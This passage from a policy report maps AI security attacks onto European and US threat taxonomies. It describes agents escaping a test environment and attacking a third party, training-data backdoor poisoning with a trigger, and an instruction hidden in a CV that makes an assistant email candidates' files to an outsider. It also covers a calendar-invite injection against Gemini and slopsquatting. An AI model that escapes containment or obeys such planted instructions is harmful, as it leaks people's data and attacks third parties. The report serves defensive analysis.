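- *ENISA 2021:* poisoning. The sub-threat of label modification doesn't apply because nobody labelled the pages.
- *BSI:* tampering with training data, in the group of poisoning attacks.
- *ANSSI:* infection in the 2024 guide, and poisoning in the 2025 analysis. The matching scenario is a malfunction in the system's responses.
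- *NIST:* backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), as an integrity violation.
- *ATLAS:* resource development\* when the attacker creates the pages, and persistence\* once the backdoor is in the model.
- *OWASP:* data and model poisoning, the fourth entry.

The lists agree well here. A security team could translate a finding from any list into any other, though for ATLAS it would have to split the attack into steps.

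The finer details are less consistent. ENISA lists processes, tools and the model as the assets affected by "data poisoning", but lists only data in its backdoor entry. A team searching the table by asset would find only one of the two entries.

NIST's categories of backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning are also hard to tell apart. Vassilev and colleagues say that a backdoor can be a word or phrase that makes a model ignore its restrictions, but their example of targeted poisoning is a model that gives bad answers to questions containing a trigger word. The product code could fall under either category. Which one a team chooses probably doesn't matter much, as long as it chooses the same one each time.

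ANSSI's category for this case depends on how the pages reached the developer. If the developer had bought them from a data broker that the attacker had compromised, the case would move to the supply chain scenario, even though the poisoned model would behave the same way. Classifying by route makes attacks awkward to count, but it helps prevent them because the developer could then demand better checks from the broker.

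The route also determines whether a control works. Vassilev and colleagues describe datasets that are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address and put false material there. If the dataset's publisher also provides a hash of each original page, the developer will notice the change. But in the product code case, the pages were false from the start, so the hashes would match.

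### Case two: an instruction hidden in a CV

Suppose a recruiter asks an AI assistant to summarise a CV. The applicant has hidden an instruction in it, in white text, for any AI system to email the other candidates' files to an outside address. The assistant can send email, and it sends the files.

- *NIST:* indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), as a privacy compromise.
- *OWASP:* prompt injection, the first entry. Disclosure of sensitive information\* describes the result, and excessive agency\* describes the weakness that allowed it.
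- *ATLAS:* initial access\* through the CV, collection\* of the files and exfiltration\* by email.
- *BSI:* indirect prompt injection, in the evasion group. Extraction of stored documents\* describes the result.
- *ANSSI:* evasion in the 2025 analysis, with "spread through connections" as the scenario. In the 2024 guide, exfiltration\* comes closest.
- *ENISA 2021:* evasion\* for the hidden text, or data disclosure\* for the leak.
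- *ENISA 2020:* "adversarial examples"\* for the hidden text, or "disclosure of personal information"\* for the leak. Neither fits well.

Vassilev and colleagues compare the attack to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a form that should contain only a name. They say the attacker needs *resource control*, the ability to change something the model will read, which the applicant here gets just by sending a CV.

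ENISA's 2020 entry on adversarial examples partly matches this case, because white text on a white page is imperceptible to the human eye. But the entry is about small disturbances that make a model less accurate. ENISA also lists integrity and availability as the properties at risk, while the main damage here is to confidentiality.

The disclosure entry does list confidentiality, but ENISA places the entry under unintentional damage and legal threats, and attributes disclosure to problems such as a lack of pseudonyms. If the recruiter's company recorded the case under both entries, its records would not show that the deliberate attack caused the leak.

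Several other 2020 entries do not apply, though they seem relevant. "Elevation-of-Privilege" concerns the model's parameters and its training data, and the candidates' files are neither. "Unauthorized access to data sets" concerns data stored with third parties, and the assistant had permission to read the files anyway.

The 2021 list is somewhat better because it includes data disclosure as a separate threat. Evasion still doesn't quite fit, since ENISA had small changes to an input in mind, whereas the applicant wrote the whole CV and added an instruction to it.

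These gaps are due more to publication dates than to a European approach. ENISA's second list came out more than a year before CISPA's first report on indirect prompt injection, and the BSI covered the attack several months before the first final edition of NIST's taxonomy came out.

### How independent are the two traditions?

ENISA and the American bodies did not draw up their lists separately.

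In 2020, ENISA considered inventing its own terminology but instead took its terms from existing work, including a NIST draft and an early threat matrix that MITRE published before ATLAS. For its lifecycle model, it drew on Microsoft and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a US research organisation, as well as European sources such as the BSI, ETSI and the European Defence Agency.

The American influence may explain an odd label in ENISA's list, which puts membership inference under "elevation of privilege". That is one of the six categories in STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme for finding threats to software, which ENISA names as one of the best-known methods of threat modelling. Membership inference would have fitted more naturally under another STRIDE category, "information disclosure".

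However, the eight main categories came from ENISA's own taxonomy for general cybersecurity. The American sources probably influenced individual terms and the lifecycle more than the overall structure.

Later ENISA publications continued to borrow from US sources. The 2021 controls rely heavily on a NIST catalogue, and the multilayer framework takes its view of social harm from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. One of the multilayer framework's two credited authors also presented NIST's draft taxonomy at an ENISA conference.

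British influence on the US taxonomy is easier to find than EU influence. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the 2025 edition. Vassilev and colleagues also cite the machine learning principles of the NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency, when they describe what a trustworthy system needs and when they advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted component. Cisco, which employs two other co-authors, calls the 2025 edition a "transatlantic partnership" meant to align the approaches of different regions. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in making the taxonomy sound important, but the author list supports its description.

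It is much less clear whether ENISA, the BSI or ANSSI influenced NIST's categories. Researchers at CISPA in Germany did help bring attention to indirect prompt injection, which is now one of NIST's main classes of attack. The US and European agencies also work together on other documents, such as this year's list for software bills of materials, which CISA co-authored with the BSI and ANSSI.

Nearly all experts give poisoned training data a prominent place in their threat lists. This is good evidence that they share a vocabulary, but weaker evidence that poisoning deserves that prominence, because they read many of the same papers and one another's reports.

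### Two attempts to combine the lists

Jilch's Austrian thesis, *A comprehensive study about the current challenges in securing AI systems* (2021), combines six sets of threats from ENISA's 2020 report, an ISO technical report, the Berryville Institute, Microsoft, MITRE and NIST. She found 157 risks and threats and grouped them under ten headings, which mostly follow data through a system, from raw data and datasets to the learning algorithm, the model and its output.

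Jilch's tenth heading, "system-wide and broad concerns", takes up about 21 of the 48 pages in the merged collection. Page counts are a rough measure, but they suggest that many threats don't belong to any one part of an AI system. This could be a problem for lists organised by asset or lifecycle stage, including ENISA's. Jilch worked before language models became common in business, so we can't use the collection to judge how well the frameworks fit together on prompt injection.

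The more recent attempt is a January 2026 white paper by Hub France IA and Campus Cyber. The working group set out to give AI and cybersecurity specialists a common description of attacks. It compiled the attacks from NIST, MITRE, OWASP and ANSSI sources. The comparison includes ENISA only for its lifecycle, which the group didn't choose.

The French group could have started with European lists but preferred American ones for most of the detail, which is telling. It also counts ANSSI's 35 recommendations among its "attack frameworks", which is slightly odd because they are controls, and readers have to infer an attack from each one. For example, they can infer from the advice to use safe model formats that someone might hide harmful code in a model file.

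The group compared lifecycles from ENISA, ANSSI, ISO and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It found ANSSI's three phases too coarse for sorting attacks, because the training phase alone covers four of the OECD's seven phases. It also found that ENISA's lifecycle covered maintenance in too little detail. The group chose the OECD's lifecycle, which ends with decommissioning, unlike ENISA's and ANSSI's. But the group's fact sheets on attacks during operation and maintenance take up about 14 pages, and the part on decommissioning takes up at most one.

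Hub France IA connects the two traditions most directly in its fact sheets. It places each attack in a lifecycle stage, as ENISA does, and matches it to ATLAS tactics. It also rates the attack's impact on availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability, and how easy the attack is to carry out, judged by the time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access it requires. Most of the original lists include neither rating. A company could use the two together to set priorities, although both are qualitative judgements.

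The white paper is less current than its date suggests. It uses the earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, even though the 2025 edition had been out for about ten months, and it leaves out OWASP's separate document on AI agents.

Hub France IA's white paper also claims that an attacker must first penetrate an AI system, and that ordinary cybersecurity defends against this first step. The CV case contradicts this, because the applicant simply sent a CV to a company that had asked for CVs. The person who published the false web pages didn't break in either. Ordinary security would have stopped many of the other attacks in the white paper, but it can't be the first line of defence against these two.

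### Is Europe risk-based and the US attack-based?

People often say that the European approach starts with risks to an organisation or to society, while the American one starts with what attackers do. The AI Act probably encourages this view because it sorts AI systems by risk.

The table gives the claim some support. All four European publications in it include accidents, which NIST and MITRE leave out. ANSSI begins with how an organisation could be harmed, while MITRE begins with an attacker gathering information.

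But there are too many counterexamples for it to be a good rule:

- NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which is about risk by name and which ENISA's authors used. Vassilev and colleagues take their concepts of security and robustness from it.
- The Berryville Institute's best-known list is a top ten of machine learning security *risks*.
- OWASP includes misinformation, which can arise without an attack.
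- The BSI's 2022 paper on neural networks sorts attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy, much as NIST does, and its 2025 guidance on evasion is entirely about attacks.
- ANSSI's 2024 guide uses three classes of attack.
- Hub France IA excludes design errors and bias because it considers them questions of ethics and robustness, not of cybersecurity in the strict sense.

ENISA's 2020 report is also a doubtful example of a risk-based approach. It uses the vocabulary of risk management but leaves out likelihood. One of its entries, "White-box, targeted or non-targeted", describes kinds of attack in the terms of the research literature and would fit in NIST's taxonomy.

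A document's purpose explains its threat categories better than its region of origin does. Taxonomies for researchers and testers tend to start with attacks, because testers have to know what to try, while guides for managers tend to start with harm, because managers have to decide what to fund. On AI security, European agencies have written more guides for managers, and the three best-known US-origin frameworks are mostly taxonomies for researchers and testers.

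A company usually needs both European and US-origin categories. Using ANSSI's method, the fictional wholesaler learned that a criminal could steal €400,000 through its payments assistant, but not how to test for the attack. In NIST's terms, the criminal needs only resource control, so the testers should send hostile invoices from outside the company rather than use an employee's login. They should also check whether the assistant can release a payment by itself, which OWASP covers under excessive agency.

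## How well do the frameworks fit observed attacks?

A company can use a threat list to set priorities only if the list resembles what attackers do. ENISA, the BSI and ANSSI also report on the attacks they know about, so their lists can be checked against those reports. The reports contain a lot about attackers who use AI but little about attacks on AI systems.

### What the agencies have counted

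In its latest general threat landscape, ENISA (2026) describes incidents that affected the EU in 2025. Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) reports that there were 8,257. ENISA found most of the incidents in open sources and added anonymised information from member states and partner organisations.

Attempts to overload websites and online services made up 51.3% of the incidents, and unauthorised access made up 39.5%. Attacks on AI systems could be among the remaining 760 or so incidents, or they could be recorded as unauthorised access. For example, if an AI assistant followed an instruction hidden in an email and sent out a company's invoices, ENISA could correctly record the incident as unauthorised access, and that label wouldn't show that an AI system was involved.

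The report has chapters on cybercrime, state-linked groups, information manipulation, hacktivists and vulnerabilities, but none on attacks against AI. ENISA does say that attackers increasingly treat AI as a target as well as a tool, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*, a Romanian news report. ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU with AI-driven phishing* reports that the previous edition had already called AI a new point of exposure.

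The total is much higher than the 4,875 incidents analysed in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2026). The increase is not reliable evidence of a trend, because the earlier edition covered July 2024 to June 2025 and the two periods overlap by six months.

The BSI's annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026 and raises the agency's assessment from "tense" to "tense to critical", citing AI and attacks that exploit software flaws. The figures mostly describe ordinary software. For example, the average time between a flaw becoming known and attackers exploiting it fell from 53 days to 25, and to eight in the second quarter of 2026, according to Krone's *IT-Sicherheitslage ist „angespannt bis kritisch“*.

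Only ANSSI's *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) has a separate chapter on attacks against AI systems, and the chapter is less than two pages long.

| Report | Period | What it counts | Where the information comes from | AI systems as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's threat landscape | January–December 2025 | 8,257 incidents | Mainly open sources | No chapter of their own |
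| BSI's annual report | July 2025–June 2026 | Software flaws, attacks on them, infected devices, ransomware complaints | The BSI's monitoring and complaints from victims, among others | Part of a growing number of targets |
| ANSSI's generative AI overview | 2025 | No total | Mostly published reports, with some of ANSSI's own observations | A short chapter |

### Poisoning is on every list, but ANSSI knows of no case

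ANSSI wrote in February 2026 that it had received no reports of an attacker tampering with a generative model's training data. Yet all three agencies give this kind of attack, known as poisoning, a prominent place in their frameworks.

A model with a well-hidden backdoor could be in use without anyone knowing, so the lack of incident figures for poisoning doesn't prove that the frameworks are wrong. ANSSI cites an analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which reportedly found that 250 malicious documents can be enough to poison a model, however large its training data. In a collection of 100 million documents, that would be 0.00025%. Poisoning therefore looks feasible, but a company has no incident figures to help it decide how much to spend on preventing it.

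The incidents ANSSI does describe are more ordinary. In 2022 and 2023, criminals used password-stealing malware to take over more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they sold on forums. In June 2023, Samsung employees put sensitive information about semiconductors into ChatGPT. Both incidents fit the frameworks well. The BSI lists leaked inputs among its risks, and ANSSI's risk analysis covers staff who use public AI tools without approval. Neither incident required knowledge of machine learning, which supports ENISA's advice to start with ordinary security.

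### Four recent cases

These cases from 2025 and 2026 are more specific to AI. The last column is a judgement based on the agencies' own definitions.

| Case | Role of the AI system | Closest European category | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious add-ons and models | A way into the user's computer | Supply chain attack (ANSSI) | Good |
| Malware under an invented library name | Source of a mistake that an attacker exploits | Placing malware where others will install it (BSI) | Fair |
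| Instructions in a meeting invitation | Victim, and the means of stealing data | Indirect prompt injection (BSI); spread through connections (ANSSI) | Good, but poor in ENISA's lists |
| Agents that left a test environment | Source of the harm | Failures or malfunctions (ENISA, 2020) | Poor |

ANSSI's supply chain scenario and ENISA's "compromise of components" both describe attacks through malicious add-ons and models. In its report on the first half of 2026, the security company ESET (2026) classed more than 3,000 "skills", apparently add-ons for AI agents, as clearly malicious. ANSSI similarly warns that some open models that write program code may install a backdoor as soon as a developer downloads them. ESET counted malicious add-ons rather than victims, and one add-on that thousands of people installed could do more harm than all the others together.

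In 2024, ANSSI and the BSI warned that an attacker could publish malware under a library name that a coding assistant had made up. ANSSI now reports that attackers do this, which it calls "slopsquatting", but it gives no number of victims. The BSI's category fits the attacker's action better than the assistant's, because nobody has to manipulate the assistant. The assistant makes a mistake that the attacker has anticipated, so the case combines an invented fact with an attack, which the BSI lists in separate groups.

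Early in 2026, the newsletter Last Week in AI described a flaw in Google's Gemini that let an attacker access private calendar data by putting instructions in a meeting invitation. The newsletter doesn't report that criminals used the flaw, so this is evidence of a weakness rather than of an attack on a real victim. It belongs in the same places in the European lists as the instruction hidden in a CV.

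The newsletter links the flaw to a "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads material from outsiders and can send information out. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft. But the assistant must read the calendar to be useful, and invitations come from other people, so the realistic choice is usually to restrict what it can send, as ANSSI and the BSI both recommend.

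Krone's account of the BSI report mentions AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and attacked third parties. It doesn't name the cases, but one from July matches the description. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates such models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

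The European AI frameworks have no category that fits this well. As far as METR's main findings show, nobody poisoned the agents or gave them hidden instructions. "Failure or malfunction" in ENISA's 2021 list means that an application fails or becomes unavailable, whereas these agents were working too well. The BSI's first group covers harm without malicious intent, but its entries concern problems such as poor answers and excessive trust.

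The underlying problem is that the frameworks protect the assets of the organisation using them. ENISA's definition of risk refers to harm "for the organisation", and an organisation's list of assets contains its own servers and data. Hugging Face's servers would not have been on OpenAI's list. A developer using the framework might still consider damage to its own reputation, but that only indirectly addresses whether its agents could attack another organisation.

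When an AI agent attacks without being told to, the general scheme in the BSI's annual report describes the attack better than the agency's AI catalogue does. In that scheme, a threat meets a vulnerable target, and the damage depends on how well the target can resist. The scheme applies whether the threat is a criminal, a malicious program or such an agent.

The agencies' controls also fit the observed attacks better than their categories do. The zero trust principles of ANSSI and the BSI include closed environments, monitoring and a way to stop the system. These are sensible measures against a runaway agent, although the agents' escape shows that a test environment can fail.

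### What ENISA's advisers asked for

Beltrán Pardo and colleagues made two requests directly relevant to these cases in their June 2025 opinion paper for the ENISA Advisory Group. All 13 authors advise ENISA, but their opinions are not binding.

ENISA's advisers wanted a practical guide to securing AI systems and an analysis of where EU policy falls short of it. Related proposals included a list of resources sorted by type of risk and type of system, and a library of worked examples. The request implies that the advisers didn't think ENISA's existing reports told organisations clearly enough what to do.

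The other request was for a process to report, validate and disclose vulnerabilities in AI systems. It would specify each party's responsibilities, the deadlines and the steps for fixing each vulnerability. ENISA could create a new process or add AI to the existing one.

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software normally tells the manufacturer, which releases a corrected version before the details become public. This works less well for an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation. The developer can block one wording, but another may still work, so it is hard to say when the flaw is fixed. With a poisoned model, the finder may not even know whether to contact the dataset's publisher, the model's developer or the company whose product uses the model.

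ENISA's 2021 list of vulnerabilities covers general weaknesses, so it doesn't help with disclosure, which deals with a flaw in a particular product that somebody has to fix.

Beltrán Pardo and colleagues also asked for recovery procedures that check whether a retrained model still contains a backdoor. They suggested including AI incidents in Cyber Europe, ENISA's crisis exercise, and setting up a centre for sharing information about AI threats and incidents.

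It is unclear whether ENISA has acted on the two main requests. Its July 2026 paper on the most advanced models contains neither the guide nor the disclosure process, and does not revise the 2020 taxonomy. The paper mentions model poisoning once, without defining it.

### ENISA and the Commission turn to attacks made with AI

The July paper is mainly about attackers who use AI to exploit flaws in ordinary software. ENISA expects that they will sometimes have a working attack before a patch exists. It also says that freely downloadable models may match the most advanced ones within 9 to 12 months.

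One unnamed organisation told ENISA that it had recorded about 80 confirmed flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. When it began using the most advanced AI tools, the number reached about 500 *a day*, roughly 90 times the early 2026 rate. These figures come from a single organisation, so they may not be typical.

ENISA calls one of the resulting problems the "Authority Gap". If a committee has to approve every change to a system, it can't respond to an attack that takes minutes. Automatic corrections would be faster, but they could also break the system. (ENISA announces seven such challenges and then lists eight.)

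Only about two of the paper's 15 recommendations clearly concern protecting AI systems. They are that national authorities should learn to evaluate products that contain AI, and that defenders should secure the computers and browsers on which agents work. Elsewhere, ENISA warns that attackers are compromising the AI supply chain to get inside organisations. It also tells developers to build constraints "stronger than a guardrail" into models, but doesn't explain how.

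The European Commission's action plan has a similar emphasis. The Commission wants to fix flaws faster, support open-source security, give European organisations access to AI tools for defence and train specialists to use them. Its plan to build an EU capacity for evaluating AI models is the most relevant to the case of the escaped agents, because one of its aims is to understand the risks of advanced models before their release.

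Under the plan, ENISA will also issue guidance from the third quarter of 2026. The Commission's factsheet describes this as protection against "AI-enable AI cybersecurity". The phrase is garbled, but the context suggests it means attacks made with AI, so this may not be the guide that the Advisory Group wanted.

This shift is understandable, given the BSI's figures on how quickly attackers now exploit flaws. In November 2026 the Commission confirmed that attackers had used AI in a cyberattack against it, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026). Faster fixes also protect the ordinary software around a model, but a fully updated email assistant may still follow an instruction hidden in a message.

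### What the incident record cannot show

The agencies see some attacks much more easily than others. Hacktivists who take down a ministry's website want publicity, so open sources are a good way to find their attacks. Someone who reads a company's files through its AI assistant wants to stay hidden, and the company may never notice. ANSSI (2026) also warns that its general overview of threats to France is not exhaustive. A low count of attacks on AI could therefore mean that they are rare or hard to see.

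The agencies also have no common reporting format. ENISA counts incidents, the BSI combines several measures in an index, and ANSSI describes examples. Their reporting periods differ too. In an annex, Beltrán Pardo and colleagues ask whether it matters that an attacker used AI, and whether a faked video counts as a cyberattack. Until the agencies settle such questions, adding their figures together would be meaningless.

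More reports won't necessarily help, because ENISA expects mandatory reporting to increase the volume sharply, possibly beyond what national authorities can handle. A useful report on an AI incident would at least cover whether the AI system was the target, the attacker's tool or the source of the harm, how the attacker got in, and which controls were in place, since otherwise nobody can learn which ones failed.

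The biggest gap is in the evidence on whether following a framework reduces harm. None of the three agencies' AI frameworks comes with a comparison between organisations that adopted it and those that didn't. Such a comparison would be difficult. Suppose one company in 200 suffers a serious attack on an AI system each year, and a framework halves that risk. A researcher would expect about five attacks among 1,000 companies that don't use the framework and two or three among 1,000 that do, a difference that chance could easily produce. The companies with the framework might even report more attacks, because they keep better logs.

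Researchers would also have to check what companies had actually done. According to Krone, 90% of the small and medium-sized firms in the BSI's survey rated their cybersecurity as good or very good, but firms that took a BSI risk check met only 55% of the minimum requirements on average. Companies may also have controls they don't use. ENISA cites research in which 75% of breaches had left traces in logs that should have raised an alarm, but the signals were spread across different tools and nobody acted on them.
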